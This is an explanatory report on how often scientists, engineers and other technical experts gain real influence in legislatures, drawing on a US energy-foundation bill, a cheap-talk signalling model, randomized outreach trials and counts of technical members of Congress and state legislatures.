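# How often technical experts gain real influence inside legislatures

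## What counts as technical expertise and as influence in a legislature

Some scientists, engineers, programmers and mathematicians work inside legislatures as members, staff, year-long fellows or analysts in their research bodies. Advocates of these careers often argue that a few technical people in the right offices can improve laws on subjects such as energy, encryption and artificial intelligence. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on who counts as a technical expert and what counts as influence.

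A technical expert is a person with graduate training or professional work in natural science, engineering, computing or mathematics. This definition is somewhat arbitrary at the edges, since it includes a self-taught software developer but excludes a lawyer with an undergraduate physics degree. Physicians are a large group with their own route into politics, and including them can greatly increase a count of "scientists in office", so it is better to count them separately where the data allow.

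Influence is a change in what a legislature produces, or in how its members reason, that would not have happened without the expert. It is hard to show that the change would not have happened otherwise, and promotional accounts tend to leave out that requirement.

### Four ways in

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected member | The legislature | Nobody formally, though party leaders and voters apply pressure | Voters; in the US Congress also the chamber, by a two-thirds vote |
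| Permanent staffer | The legislature, from a member's or committee's budget | The member, or the committee's chair or senior minority member | In practice the same people |
| Fellow | Usually an outside sponsor | The host office | The host office or the sponsor; otherwise the term runs out, usually after a year |
| In-house adviser | The legislature, through a support agency | The agency's managers, often in response to members' requests | The agency, under its personnel rules |

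Permanent staff in the US Congress work either in a personal office, which serves one member, or for a committee, where most negotiation over bill text takes place. Neither job is secure, and a staff scientist whose boss overrules them has nowhere to appeal. In the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Model Employee Handbook*, new staff acknowledge that they "serve at the pleasure of the Office", which can dismiss them without cause or notice unless this breaks discrimination law or House rules.

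Fellowships are an exception to the House of Representatives' ban on private supplements to its offices' budgets, whether in money or in free labour. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as someone who serves temporarily through an established mid-career education programme while a sponsoring employer keeps paying their salary. The office should not assign the fellow work that benefits the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a pharmaceutical company pays for its scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee, which may accept her provided she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. This condition is a real constraint in any field where most experts work for the firms that a bill would regulate. Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, and the House cannot technically enforce its rules against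 them, even though they may speak in a member's name. There are also few fellows. TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress, lists 15 for 2026 in its announcement *Where They're Serving*.

In-house advisers work for nonpartisan agencies such as the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. No single member can fire them, but control of the agencies is in dispute. Since 1980, a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders has recommended candidates to head GAO before the president nominates someone and the Senate votes on confirmation. In November 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior budget official, before the commission could recommend anyone (Political Wire, *Trump Sidelines Congress in GAO Pick*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic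 leader, responded that a Democratic majority would hold to a bipartisan process (Heckman, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, 2026). The House had already voted in June to take over the appointment of the librarian of Congress (Roll Call, *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power*, 2026).

### How one bill became law

The Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation is a nonprofit that raises private money to help commercialise technology from the US Department of Energy. The bill to create it is useful to follow because fellows, a think tank, committee leaders and members all contributed to it, and because its successive texts are public. Like most bills, it did not take a tidy path. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the process as "rarely predictable",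 with many bills skipping the textbook sequence.

The idea had been circulating since Congress created a similar foundation for agricultural research in 2014. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposed an energy version in a December 2016 report. *S&T Fellows Make a Lasting Difference* (Henneberry, 2022) recounts that two fellows, Yan Zheng from Senator Chris Coons's office and Brian Crone from the office of Ben Ray Luján, then a member of the House, met at an ITIF presentation in 2016. They turned the idea into a bipartisan bill. Fellows have the most freedom at this stage because senior people have not yet taken positions. Someone with time and subject knowledge can draft a proposal, and lawyers in the chamber's Legislative Counsel office help put it into statutory language, though only a member can introduce it.

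Coons, Luján and two Republican colleagues championed the bill in the Congress that began in 2017. It did not pass, and unpassed bills die when a two-year Congress ends, so the sponsors reintroduced it in June 2019 with twelve more House cosponsors, seven Republicans and five Democrats (Senator Chris Coons's office, 2019, *Sens. Coons, Graham, Reps. Luján, Wilson introduce bipartisan, bicameral bill*). Fellows and personal-office staff can do well at recruiting cosponsors. But the committee chair chooses which bills get a hearing or a markup (the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a text), and committees receive far more bills than they can take up.

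In September 2020 the House passed the proposal inside a larger energy bill, but it was dropped during negotiations with the Senate. The House Science Committee Republicans' *Partnerships for Energy Security and Innovation Act Summary* attributes this to objections from the Senate's Republican majority that negotiators could not settle in time. Party leaders, committee members and their staff do most of this kind of bargaining. A fellow in a sponsor's office can supply arguments but has no formal role in the negotiations.

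The sponsors tried again in April 2021, with Ben Ray Luján now in the Senate. In May, senators voted 83–14 to attach the bill to an economic competitiveness package, according to *Senate Votes to Create DOE Foundation Incentivizing Energy Research and Innovation*, from Luján's office. A House version followed in July, and the Science Committee's chair and its senior Republican both cosponsored it.

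The committee's influence is visible in the law's wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Partnerships for Energy Security and Innovation Act* (2021) barred Energy Department employees from sitting on the foundation's board, while the U.S. Senate's *Partnerships for Energy Security and Innovation Act of 2021* (2021), as introduced, did not. The U.S. Code's *Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation* now includes that ban and two other House additions, on intellectual property and on bringing under-represented groups and regions into energy technology. It also keeps some of the Senate's language, saying the foundation is to "accelerate" the commercialisation of energy technology, where the House draft had "enable". The law dropped "nuclear" from the Senate bill's "energy, environmental, and nuclear challenges" and "civilian" from the House bill's "civilian energy and environmental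 challenges".

Committee staff have the most influence on this kind of drafting. *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (Davis and Rybicki, 2025) notes that a House committee can propose to replace a bill's entire text. The published versions of a bill do not show which staffer wrote which line.

Members have the most influence over the next stages. In the House, the majority's leaders generally decide which bills reach the floor, and most bills considered there move under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the chamber, so individual senators can win changes by threatening delay. Congress approved the foundation as part of a much bigger bill, the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022. The Federation of American Scientists'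 *Friends of FESI* gives the foundation's first appropriation, which came later, as $3.5 million for fiscal year 2024.

The bill took about five years from first introduction to enactment, and by Henneberry's account seven fellows worked on it in turn. Other technical bills move faster. The Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act was introduced in April 2022 and became law that December, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker. A single one-year fellow could have seen almost all of that process.

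In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government sits in the legislature and normally commands a majority there. Ministers decide which bills come forward, and government lawyers draft them. A backbencher, a member with no government post, can propose amendments, but they seldom succeed unless the minister accepts them. Select committees question ministers and publish reports, but mostly do not handle the text of bills. An expert in the British Parliament therefore changes law mainly by persuading a minister or becoming one. In the European Union, normally only the European Commission can propose a law, but one member of the European Parliament, the rapporteur, leads the Parliament's work on each proposal and has considerable say over amendments.

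### A ladder of influence

People who say an expert "shaped" a law can mean very different things. Their claims fall into five levels, from weaker to stronger, and each level needs its own evidence.

1. **Present in the room.** A payroll record or a placement announcement is enough.
2. **Asked for advice.** This needs a trace of the request, such as a dated memo or the word of the person who asked. The adviser's own recollection is weaker. In an account that IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, published, its 2019 fellow Ethan Keeler recalled advising Senator Maria Cantwell on subjects from artificial intelligence to 5G, and contributing legislative text. That is credible, but it is his own description.
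3. **Text changed.** This needs a draft from before and a draft from after, plus something that ties the difference to the person.
4. **Provision enacted.** The changed words, or a recognisable descendant of them, have to appear in the statute.
5. **Major law enacted that would otherwise have failed.** Documents alone cannot settle this. The evidence has to bear on what would have happened instead: how close the vote was, whether anyone else stood ready to sponsor the bill, how similar bills fared without such a person. Testimony from opponents is worth more here than testimony from friends.

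The first two rungs measure access. Even the third and fourth count as influence only if nobody else would have made the same change. For the energy foundation, the public texts are good evidence that provisions from the House version reached the statute. The evidence for the fellows' share in that comes mostly from Henneberry, who worked for IEEE-USA, which sponsored two of them.

The ladder also omits some kinds of influence. A staffer who talks a member out of an unworkable clause has clearly had influence, but may leave no draft behind. A higher rung does not always mean a more important contribution, either. Correcting one definition in a bill that was going to pass anyway can matter more than getting a minor provision of one's own enacted.

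### Base rates and the cases people remember

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, before anyone considers what is special about the new one. Those past cases are called the reference class, and choosing a different class can change the base rate by a factor of a hundred.

In an invented example, 1,000 technical experts apply for legislative fellowships over a decade, and the programmes accept 50. Five of the fellows get a provision enacted, and none of the rejected applicants does. The sponsor later publishes profiles of six former fellows, including four of the successful five. The success rate is then 0.5% among applicants, 10% among fellows and 67% among profiled fellows. The first figure is the better starting point for someone deciding whether to apply, and the second for someone holding an offer. The third, which is the one readers take from success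 stories, is no guide for either of them.

Narrowing the class to people more like oneself helps only until the sample becomes too small. Suppose six of the 50 were computer scientists working for committees, and two of those succeeded. The success rate would be 33%, but if one of the two had failed, it would be 17%. Any estimate for someone with AI safety expertise has this problem, because there are few close precedents.

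A base rate also does not show what the person contributed, because it can include a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who was chosen and not from what was done to or by them. Fellowship programmes pick able people who already want to work on policy, and offices then choose too, since the House allows members to select or approve the participants who work for them. An office that takes an energy scientist may have been planning an energy bill anyway. In the invented example, if 8% of similar offices without a fellow also got a comparable provision enacted, the fellows' 10% would be a gain of about two percentage points.

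The 8% is a proxy for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the expert. Nobody can observe this directly for a single bill, so confident claims about single bills deserve suspicion. Henneberry asks whether the energy foundation would have happened without the fellows, answers "Certainly not", and says the idea came from a fellow. But by her own account the fellows heard the idea at ITIF's event, and she writes earlier only that the foundation "may never have happened" without them. ITIF's *The Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation* (2022) covers the same history, presents the think tank as the idea's champion and mentions no congressional fellow. More than sixty organisations had called for passage, the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended such a foundation, and several other agencies already had one.

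The fellows plausibly still helped the law pass sooner, or kept the bill from being forgotten after 2020. Many think-tank proposals never find anyone to draft them, and a bill that dies at the end of one Congress needs someone who remembers it in the next. But given the 83–14 vote and that much outside support, the bill could probably have passed without them.

Famous successes also mislead, because failures rarely get written up. In a statement about the pandemic published by New America, a think tank, the founder of TechCongress counted 22 technologists sent into Congress since Covid-19 hit. The founder credited them with writing technology provisions in the relief packages, exposing gaps in official mortality data, and getting a bill on emergency medical supplies signed into law. These claims may be accurate, but the statement omits how many of the 22 contributed to any of this work and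 how many spent the year on work that produced no results.

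## Why lawmakers might listen to experts, and what experiments have found

Experiments can show roughly what would have happened without expert advice, which success stories cannot. Researchers randomly choose which offices hear from an expert, then compare them with the rest. They have run several of these experiments on American legislators and a large one on Brazilian mayors. The results are easier to interpret alongside the main theories of why lawmakers would listen to experts, which disagree about who responds to advice and what changes when they do.

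### Advice from someone with different goals

Lawmakers vote on policies but care about outcomes, and they often do not know which policy leads to which outcome. The informational theory starts from this problem. An expert who does know can help, but may want a different outcome from the lawmaker. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much useful advice an expert will give despite this conflict. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel applied the idea to legislatures in *Collective Decision Making and Standing Committees* (1987).

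In a simple version of the model, the right policy for the lawmaker is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the expert knows this number. The lawmaker's loss is the squared distance between the chosen policy and the right one. Without advice, the lawmaker's best guess is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the expert always wants a policy 0.1 higher than the right one for the lawmaker. If the lawmaker took exact reports at face value, the expert would add 0.1 to each of them. If the lawmaker learned to subtract 0.1, the expert would exaggerate more, and soon the exact numbers would carry no information. Vaguer advice can still work. Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", switching at some cut-off *c*. After "low" the lawmaker's best choice is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and after "high" it is the middle of the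 upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. When the right policy is exactly *c*, an expert with bias *b* wants *c* + *b*. For the expert to have no reason to lie on either side of the cut-off, that point must lie halfway between the lawmaker's two choices:

*c* + *b* = (2*c* + 1)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the lawmaker chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. The right policy falls in a range of width *w* with probability *w*, and the average loss within that range is *w*²/12. The overall loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The biased expert's one-word message reduces the loss by about 63%.

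| Expert's bias | Distinct messages the lawmaker can believe | Lawmaker's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact numbers | 0 |
| 0.05 | Three | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Two | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | No credible advice | 0.083 |

The table shows best cases, because the expert could always talk nonsense and the lawmaker ignore it. At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off reaches zero, so the expert would say "high" whatever the truth and the lawmaker would learn nothing. The expert knows the same amount in every row. More technical knowledge would not help an adviser whom the office sees as an advocate for something else.

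The model assumes that advisers give up nothing by speaking and that the lawmaker cannot check what they say. Real advisers can often be more credible than this implies. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, note that advice may influence legislators more if they can verify it or deal with the same adviser repeatedly.

Gilligan and Krehbiel studied why legislatures give committees special powers. A member who takes the time to become an expert does all the work, while colleagues share the benefit. Limiting amendments to a committee's bills gives its members a reason to do that work and share what they learn. In later work they argued that a group with mixed views is more believable than one that leans heavily one way. This suggests that an expert working for a bipartisan body should persuade more people than an equally able expert from an interest group.

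### Help for people who already agree

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed a different account in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). They argued that legislators lack the time to work on every cause they support. A lobbyist who gives a sympathetic member research, draft text and political intelligence helps that member do more work on a shared cause, without changing the member's opinion. Hall and Deardorff were writing about lobbyists, but the argument extends easily to a scientist who offers a legislator's office free help.

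On this account, experts should spend their time with allies and expect effort from them, but should expect to convert few other legislators. The theory is hard to test against the informational one because both predict the largest response among like-minded legislators. Their predictions differ more when the expert brings bad news. Learning that a bill has a serious flaw should make a lawmaker who is uncertain about it less supportive, but gives one who only lacks time no such reason to withdraw. An ally might still use the expert's help to repair the bill.

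### What lawmakers do with research

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how officials use research, distinguished kinds of use that advocates of "evidence-based policy" tend to treat as one. In instrumental use, research directly shapes a decision, as when a committee sets a safety limit because a study supports that number. In conceptual use, research changes how people understand a problem, and the effect may appear years later in decisions that cite no study. In symbolic use, which later researchers often call tactical use, politicians cite research to defend positions they have already taken.

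Weiss's categories are useful because an experiment can easily detect one kind of research use and miss another, though they do not predict which kind will dominate. A citation count, for instance, cannot distinguish a member who was persuaded by a study from one whose staff looked for a study to support the member's position. Symbolic use is probably common in Congress. Furnas, LaPira and Wang compared the scientific papers that committees and think tanks cited between 1995 and 2021 and found very little overlap between the two parties, according to The Journalist's Resource.

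Two books examine when expertise matters in Congress. Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), studied the Office of Technology Assessment, the research agency that Congress closed in 1995. He argued that an agency that answers to many politicians in both parties protects itself by staying neutral, whereas an adviser who depends on one politician is under pressure to be loyal. Kevin Esterling, in *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2004), put more weight on how settled the research is. When evidence about a policy's effects is fairly settled, interest groups have reason to use it in their arguments and members have reason to listen. Otherwise, the debate is more likely to depend on other considerations.

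Both arguments imply that results from a quiet, well-studied subject may not carry over to a contested one, and the experimenters mostly chose quiet subjects: child welfare, veterans' benefits and reminder letters to taxpayers.

### The trial in Congress

The most ambitious experiment took place in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021). In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that matches academics with congressional offices working on child and family policy. They randomly assigned 96 offices to the programme or to a control group that received publicly available research materials. They separately randomised 226 researchers to take part or to receive a standard course on engaging with policymakers.

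In a treated office, a trained coordinator first met staff to find out what they were working on and what evidence they needed, then found researchers with relevant knowledge and set up meetings. Offices could ask for factsheets, briefings, testimony, or comments on draft bills. The researchers were not supposed to lobby. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests and about 30 researchers spent some 288 hours responding. So there was some demand, but each researcher gave only around ten hours on average.

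To measure the effect on legislation, coders read 4,372 bills and resolutions that members in the trial had introduced before and after the programme began, and picked out those on children and families. They searched these for language that showed research use, such as references to scientific findings, statistical results or calls for new studies. In the six months after the programme started, the offices introduced 2,029 bills and resolutions. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained such language.

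Treated offices were no more likely than control offices to introduce child and family bills, but 23.3% more of them introduced at least one with research language. The share introducing bills without such language was 20.8% lower. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The published percentages fit a sample of 92 offices, about 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. If the 23.3% difference is in percentage points and the groups were equal in size, it amounts to about 11 offices, with a simple 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 42 points. If it is a relative increase, the difference is only about six offices and could easily be due to chance. The first reading is more likely, because Crowley and Scott, writing in Issues in Science and Technology (*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers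 and Policymakers Together*), call the difference statistically significant.

Crowley and colleagues also surveyed staff on how much they valued research. Treated offices scored 7% higher on conceptual use (p = 0.04), which means using research to understand issues, but there was no detectable difference on instrumental use (p = 0.77) or tactical use (p = 0.36). Staff knew which offices had received help, and those who had just spent months with friendly academics may well have rated research more favorably as a result. The bill coding is less open to this bias, but a bill can call for a study or contain the phrase "evidence-based" without being any better for it.

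The trial gives no evidence that any law changed. Crowley and colleagues measured bills when members introduced them and did not report an effect on enactment, which the programme was not trying to increase. On the ladder of influence, the result counts as changed text at most.

Crowley and Scott mention evidence linking citations of research to a bill's progress. In a review of 30 years of federal behavioural health legislation, bills that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as bills that did not. Juvenile justice bills that named a type of study were 65% more likely to get out of committee. But the citations were not randomly assigned. A bill with a skilled staff, a committee chair as sponsor and several rounds of redrafting is likely to cite more research, and likely to go further anyway. We therefore can't multiply the trial's effect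 by three to estimate how many new laws it would produce.

Researchers in the programme learned more about lobbying rules and came to value policy work more. Their contact with policymakers did not fall significantly, while the control group's did. The benefit was therefore mostly that the programme kept researchers from losing contact with policymakers.

The subsidy theory fits the bill results best. Offices worked on the same subject about as often as before but put more research in the text of their bills, which is roughly what free specialist help for existing projects should produce. A pure subsidy might also have increased the number of bills, but that number did not rise. The survey result looks more like Weiss's conceptual use, though it rests on one of three comparisons. Crowley and Scott helped create the programme they evaluated, so an independent replication would be more useful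 than another trial by the same team.

### Emails to state legislators

The same research group then tried a much cheaper approach, emailing research summaries to state legislators who sat on health committees. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 legislators to receive the emails and 1,016 to receive nothing. The emails went out once or twice a week for about a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, under the names of the researchers who had written the summaries. Legislators and their staff could reply, and each mailing led on average to two meaningful exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

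Legislators in the email group published 24% more social media posts that combined Covid-19 with research language. Posts with technical terms rose by 67% and posts with research-based concepts by 28%, while posts about creating or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. A computer counted these posts by searching for keywords, including concepts such as risk factors that had appeared in the emails. Some of the increase may therefore be legislators repeating phrases they had just read. They may also have understood the research better, but keyword counts don't measure understanding.

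This sample was far larger than the one in Congress, but the outcome, posting about a study, was much further from lawmaking. Posting takes little effort, and it is the kind of activity in which symbolic use of research would be common. The team also helped collaborators in Texas run a smaller version of the full matching programme with about 20 state legislators. This shows that the programme can run elsewhere, but the group was too small to support strong conclusions about its effects.

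Expert information may be no better than a good story at getting a legislator's attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send emails on artificial intelligence to about 7,300 state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some received factual material, some received a narrative, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others received only background on the think tank. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended an online seminar. The narratives raised engagement by 30% over the background emails, and the factual material did about equally well.

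Legislators in states with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states that had not yet passed an AI law. The second result fits the informational theory, since people facing a new subject have more to learn. The finding that stories were equally effective fits the theory less well, unless the stories also taught legislators something.

### Briefings inside a state legislature

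Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, studied something closer to the work of an expert inside a legislature. He ran the experiments in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) while serving as an intern for a state legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus. The state, which he does not name, had part-time legislators, few legislative staff, no committee for veterans' affairs, and no registered lobbyists for veterans' groups.

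The legislature once had a joint veterans committee. After it closed in a general reorganisation, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer thinks members had lost a source of information they relied on. Other things may have changed at the same time, so he set up an experiment to test the idea.

Zelizer chose 16 veterans bills and 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each legislator, he randomly picked four of the bills and explained them in a private meeting, with a one-page report on each covering the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. Nearly everyone he approached took part. Because each legislator was briefed on only some of the bills, he could compare 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing to 912 without one.

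Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1% of those on which they had none, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, the estimate is 5.0 points (1.6 to 8.4). Zelizer describes this as an increase of over 60%, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it is, since 20 briefings produced about one extra cosponsor.

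One of the bills contained a drafting error that provoked opposition from powerful interest groups, and Zelizer's briefings covered the error critically. Legislators who heard about it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, with a standard error of 9 points. Cosponsorship fell by 16 points, with a standard error of 12. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell from zero. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments for the informational theory over the subsidy theory, because the briefing reduced support. But it comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, as he acknowledges. The sponsor had also corrected the error by the time of the vote, so briefed members may partly have been reacting to a flaw that no longer existed, which is a risk of one-off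 advice.

Zelizer also found that briefings had more effect when legislators usually supported the bill's sponsor. At an average level of agreement with the sponsor, briefed legislators cosponsored 10.7% of bills and unbriefed ones 5.1%, while at low levels of agreement the briefing made little difference. But the result is statistically clear only when Zelizer measures agreement during the same session as the briefings, and the briefings might have affected that agreement. When he uses agreement from the previous session, the pattern has the same direction but is too noisy to rely on. Both the informational and subsidy theories predict this pattern, so it does not help decide between them.

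The next year, Zelizer repeated the experiment in the same chamber with 16 more bills. He also wanted to know whether briefings spread between legislators who shared an office suite. Combining both years gives the following estimates, in percentage points of cosponsorship, with standard errors in brackets.

| | All bills | Bills that died in committee | Bills that reached the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
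| Legislator briefed | 4.5 (1.9) | 5.2 (2.2) | 3.4 (3.3) |
| Only an officemate briefed | 3.5 (1.6) | 0.3 (1.9) | 8.6 (2.9) |
| Both briefed | 11.8 (2.9) | 9.5 (3.6) | 13.9 (5.0) |

Having an officemate who was briefed had almost four-fifths of the effect of being briefed directly, although both estimates are too imprecise to take the ratio literally. The indirect effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators ask their officemates for advice when they are about to need it. This is encouraging for experts because one well-informed member may influence others, but the spread was limited because no legislator in the study shared an office with someone from the other party.

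Camp and colleagues looked at the second year separately and found weaker evidence. The raw gap between briefed and unbriefed legislators was over 10 points, but the briefings had, by chance, disproportionately covered two popular bills. After adjusting for this, the caucus staffer's effect was 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The estimate is close to the first year's, but based on the second year alone, the true effect could easily be zero.

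In that year's experiment, a volunteer lobbyist also gave other members the same information as the staffer. He was a disabled veteran who had once interned at the legislature. His briefings had an estimated effect of −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. In three other experiments in a different state, professional lobbyists for higher education sent research to around 200 legislators at a time, mostly by email, and asked them to tweet in support of funding. Very few did, whether or not they had received the research.

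Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility. The informational theory predicts this, and it may well be true, but the direct evidence is thin. The staffer's estimate was 5.2 points higher than the volunteer's, but the standard error of that gap is about 3.7 points, so chance could account for it. The three email experiments had no staff comparison.

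*Talking Shops* (Zelizer 2022) reports two experiments in which members of a bipartisan caucus discussed randomly chosen bills. Caucus members' support for those bills roughly doubled, and it rose about as much across party lines as within them. This does not fit a simple rule that people learn only from those who share their goals. Zelizer's interviews and observations suggested that reputation and reciprocity played a part, because colleagues who have sat through each other's presentations find it harder to refuse support. An outside expert cannot trade favours of that kind. Discussion had no detectable effect on the bills' content or passage, but the experiments were too small to detect a modest one.

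### Brazilian mayors

The only one of these experiments to find a change in actual policy involved executives. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities, which holds a large convention for newly elected mayors. Of the 1,818 mayors attending, they randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on whether reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the findings of several trials, including one in Peru in which simple letters had increased compliance by 10%. Attendees also received a printed summary.

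About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminders. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the probability by an estimated 10 percentage points, or about four points when averaged across all invited mayors.

The low attendance makes this estimate less precise than the sample size suggests. A simple calculation from the numbers of municipalities gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way, though it leaves out the adjustments for background characteristics that normally narrow the range. Mayors may also have been responding more to the idea of reminder letters than to the research behind it. The session was probably not just a general reminder to collect more tax, because it did not increase the use of financial incentives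 for paying, another well-known tax measure.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the chance to buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they typically moved their estimates towards it, though around a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but far less than statistical theory recommends. A Colombian study had about 11 times the sample of a Jamaican one, but officials gave it less than twice the relative weight.

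Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials listened only to results they already agreed with. Together, the two experiments support the informational theory and are a fairly clear case of instrumental use. But a Brazilian mayor who becomes convinced that reminder letters work can order them, while a legislator would need a bill, a willing committee chair and a majority. The letters were also cheap and uncontroversial, so one would expect success under Esterling's argument.

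### Why outreach trials do not measure an expert on the payroll

A scientist who joins a legislator's staff does a different job from the researchers in these trials. The congressional programme offered meetings and documents on request, and the state experiments offered emails or a single briefing. A staff scientist is present when the office decides what to work on, and can still object when a lobbyist suggests a change weeks later. If repeated contact builds trust, the trials may understate how much a scientist on staff can do.

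Hiring also affects how closely the expert's goals match the lawmaker's, because members will tend to employ people who broadly agree with them. In the signalling model, this moves the adviser towards the top of the table, where advice is most believable, which makes the expert more useful. But the adviser will also often recommend what the member was going to do anyway, and so can seem more influential than they are. Outreach trials cannot show which effect is larger.

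Hiring a scientist also has a different alternative from the one tested in the experiments. Offices in the control groups went without some extra help, but an office that decides not to hire a scientist will usually spend the salary on someone else, perhaps a lawyer who knows the committee's procedures better. The scientist should be compared with that other person. A scientist would not always be the office's first researcher either, since about 16% of offices in the trial by Crowley and colleagues already had someone with a doctorate.

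Fellowships suit an experiment better because the office usually doesn't pay the fellow's salary. A programme could recruit more willing offices than it has fellows and assign the fellows by lottery. But the experiment would probably be too small to show much about legislation. It would need about 3,200 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 8% in the previous section's invented example, and Congress has only 535 voting members.

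## How often scientists and engineers get elected

An elected scientist can introduce bills and vote on them without first persuading a legislator's office to listen. But engineers and natural scientists hold only about 3% of the seats in Congress. Nearly 200 people with technical backgrounds ran for Congress in 2018, and about 7% of those who were not already members won.

### Engineers and scientists in Congress

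The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) counts members by the occupations in their published profiles. It lists ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and a geologist in the Congress that began in January 2025. Those 15 people are 2.8% of the 541 members, a total that includes the non-voting delegates. Counting health workers as well would roughly triple the share.

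| Who counts | Members | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, physicists, chemists and geologists | 15 | 2.8% |
| The same, plus software company executives | 20 | 3.7% |
| Engineers and scientists, plus physicians | 35 | 6.5% |
| Engineers and scientists, plus all health occupations | 48 | 8.9% |
| For comparison: members with law degrees | 187 | 34.6% |

Some members have had several occupations, so the broader rows may count a few people twice. The first row's count may be slightly low, because the profile mentions a software engineer and a computer systems analyst only in passing.

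Science, engineering and computing jobs made up about 6% of US employment in 2023, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories. Technical people's share of seats in Congress is about half that. Comparing Congress with college graduates would be fairer, since nearly all members have degrees, and would show a wider gap. Other occupations are underrepresented too. Congress has only four nurses, while lawyers, who are less than 1% of workers, hold about a third of the seats.

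Counts by degree differ from counts by occupation. Twenty members list medicine as an occupation, but 26 have medical degrees. Another 27 have doctorates, a category that includes education and ministry as well as physics. Daley's *US Scientists Running for Office in Record Numbers* reports that only one member in 2018 had a PhD in science, Bill Foster, a physicist who had worked at Fermilab.

Candidates' labels are even looser, and campaign groups have an incentive to stretch them. 314 Action, which recruits and funds Democrats with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), is the largest source of figures on scientists who run. Its October 2026 memo, *Six STEM Candidates on Frontlines of Taking Back The House* (Giagnorio, 2026), calls Christina Bohannan of Iowa an "engineer-by-training", though she made her career as a law professor. The same memo describes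 Manny Rutinel of Colorado as a former state representative and first responder, while *The STEM Swing* (Knurick, 2026) describes him as a microbiologist. Both descriptions may be true, but someone counting occupations would classify him differently from someone counting degrees.

### State legislatures

State legislatures seem to have an even smaller share of technical members. The Eagleton Institute of Politics at Rutgers University keeps a database of state legislators with backgrounds in science, engineering or healthcare. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025) reports that their number fell from 309 in September 2024 to 231 in March 2025, or from 4.09% to 3.07% of all state legislators.

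The published figures are inconsistent with the reported 25% fall. The number of scientists fell from 74 to 72, engineers from 26 to 22, and health professionals from 211 to 193. Those declines come to 24 people, but the reported total fell by 78. The three categories for 2025 sum to 287, not the reported 231.

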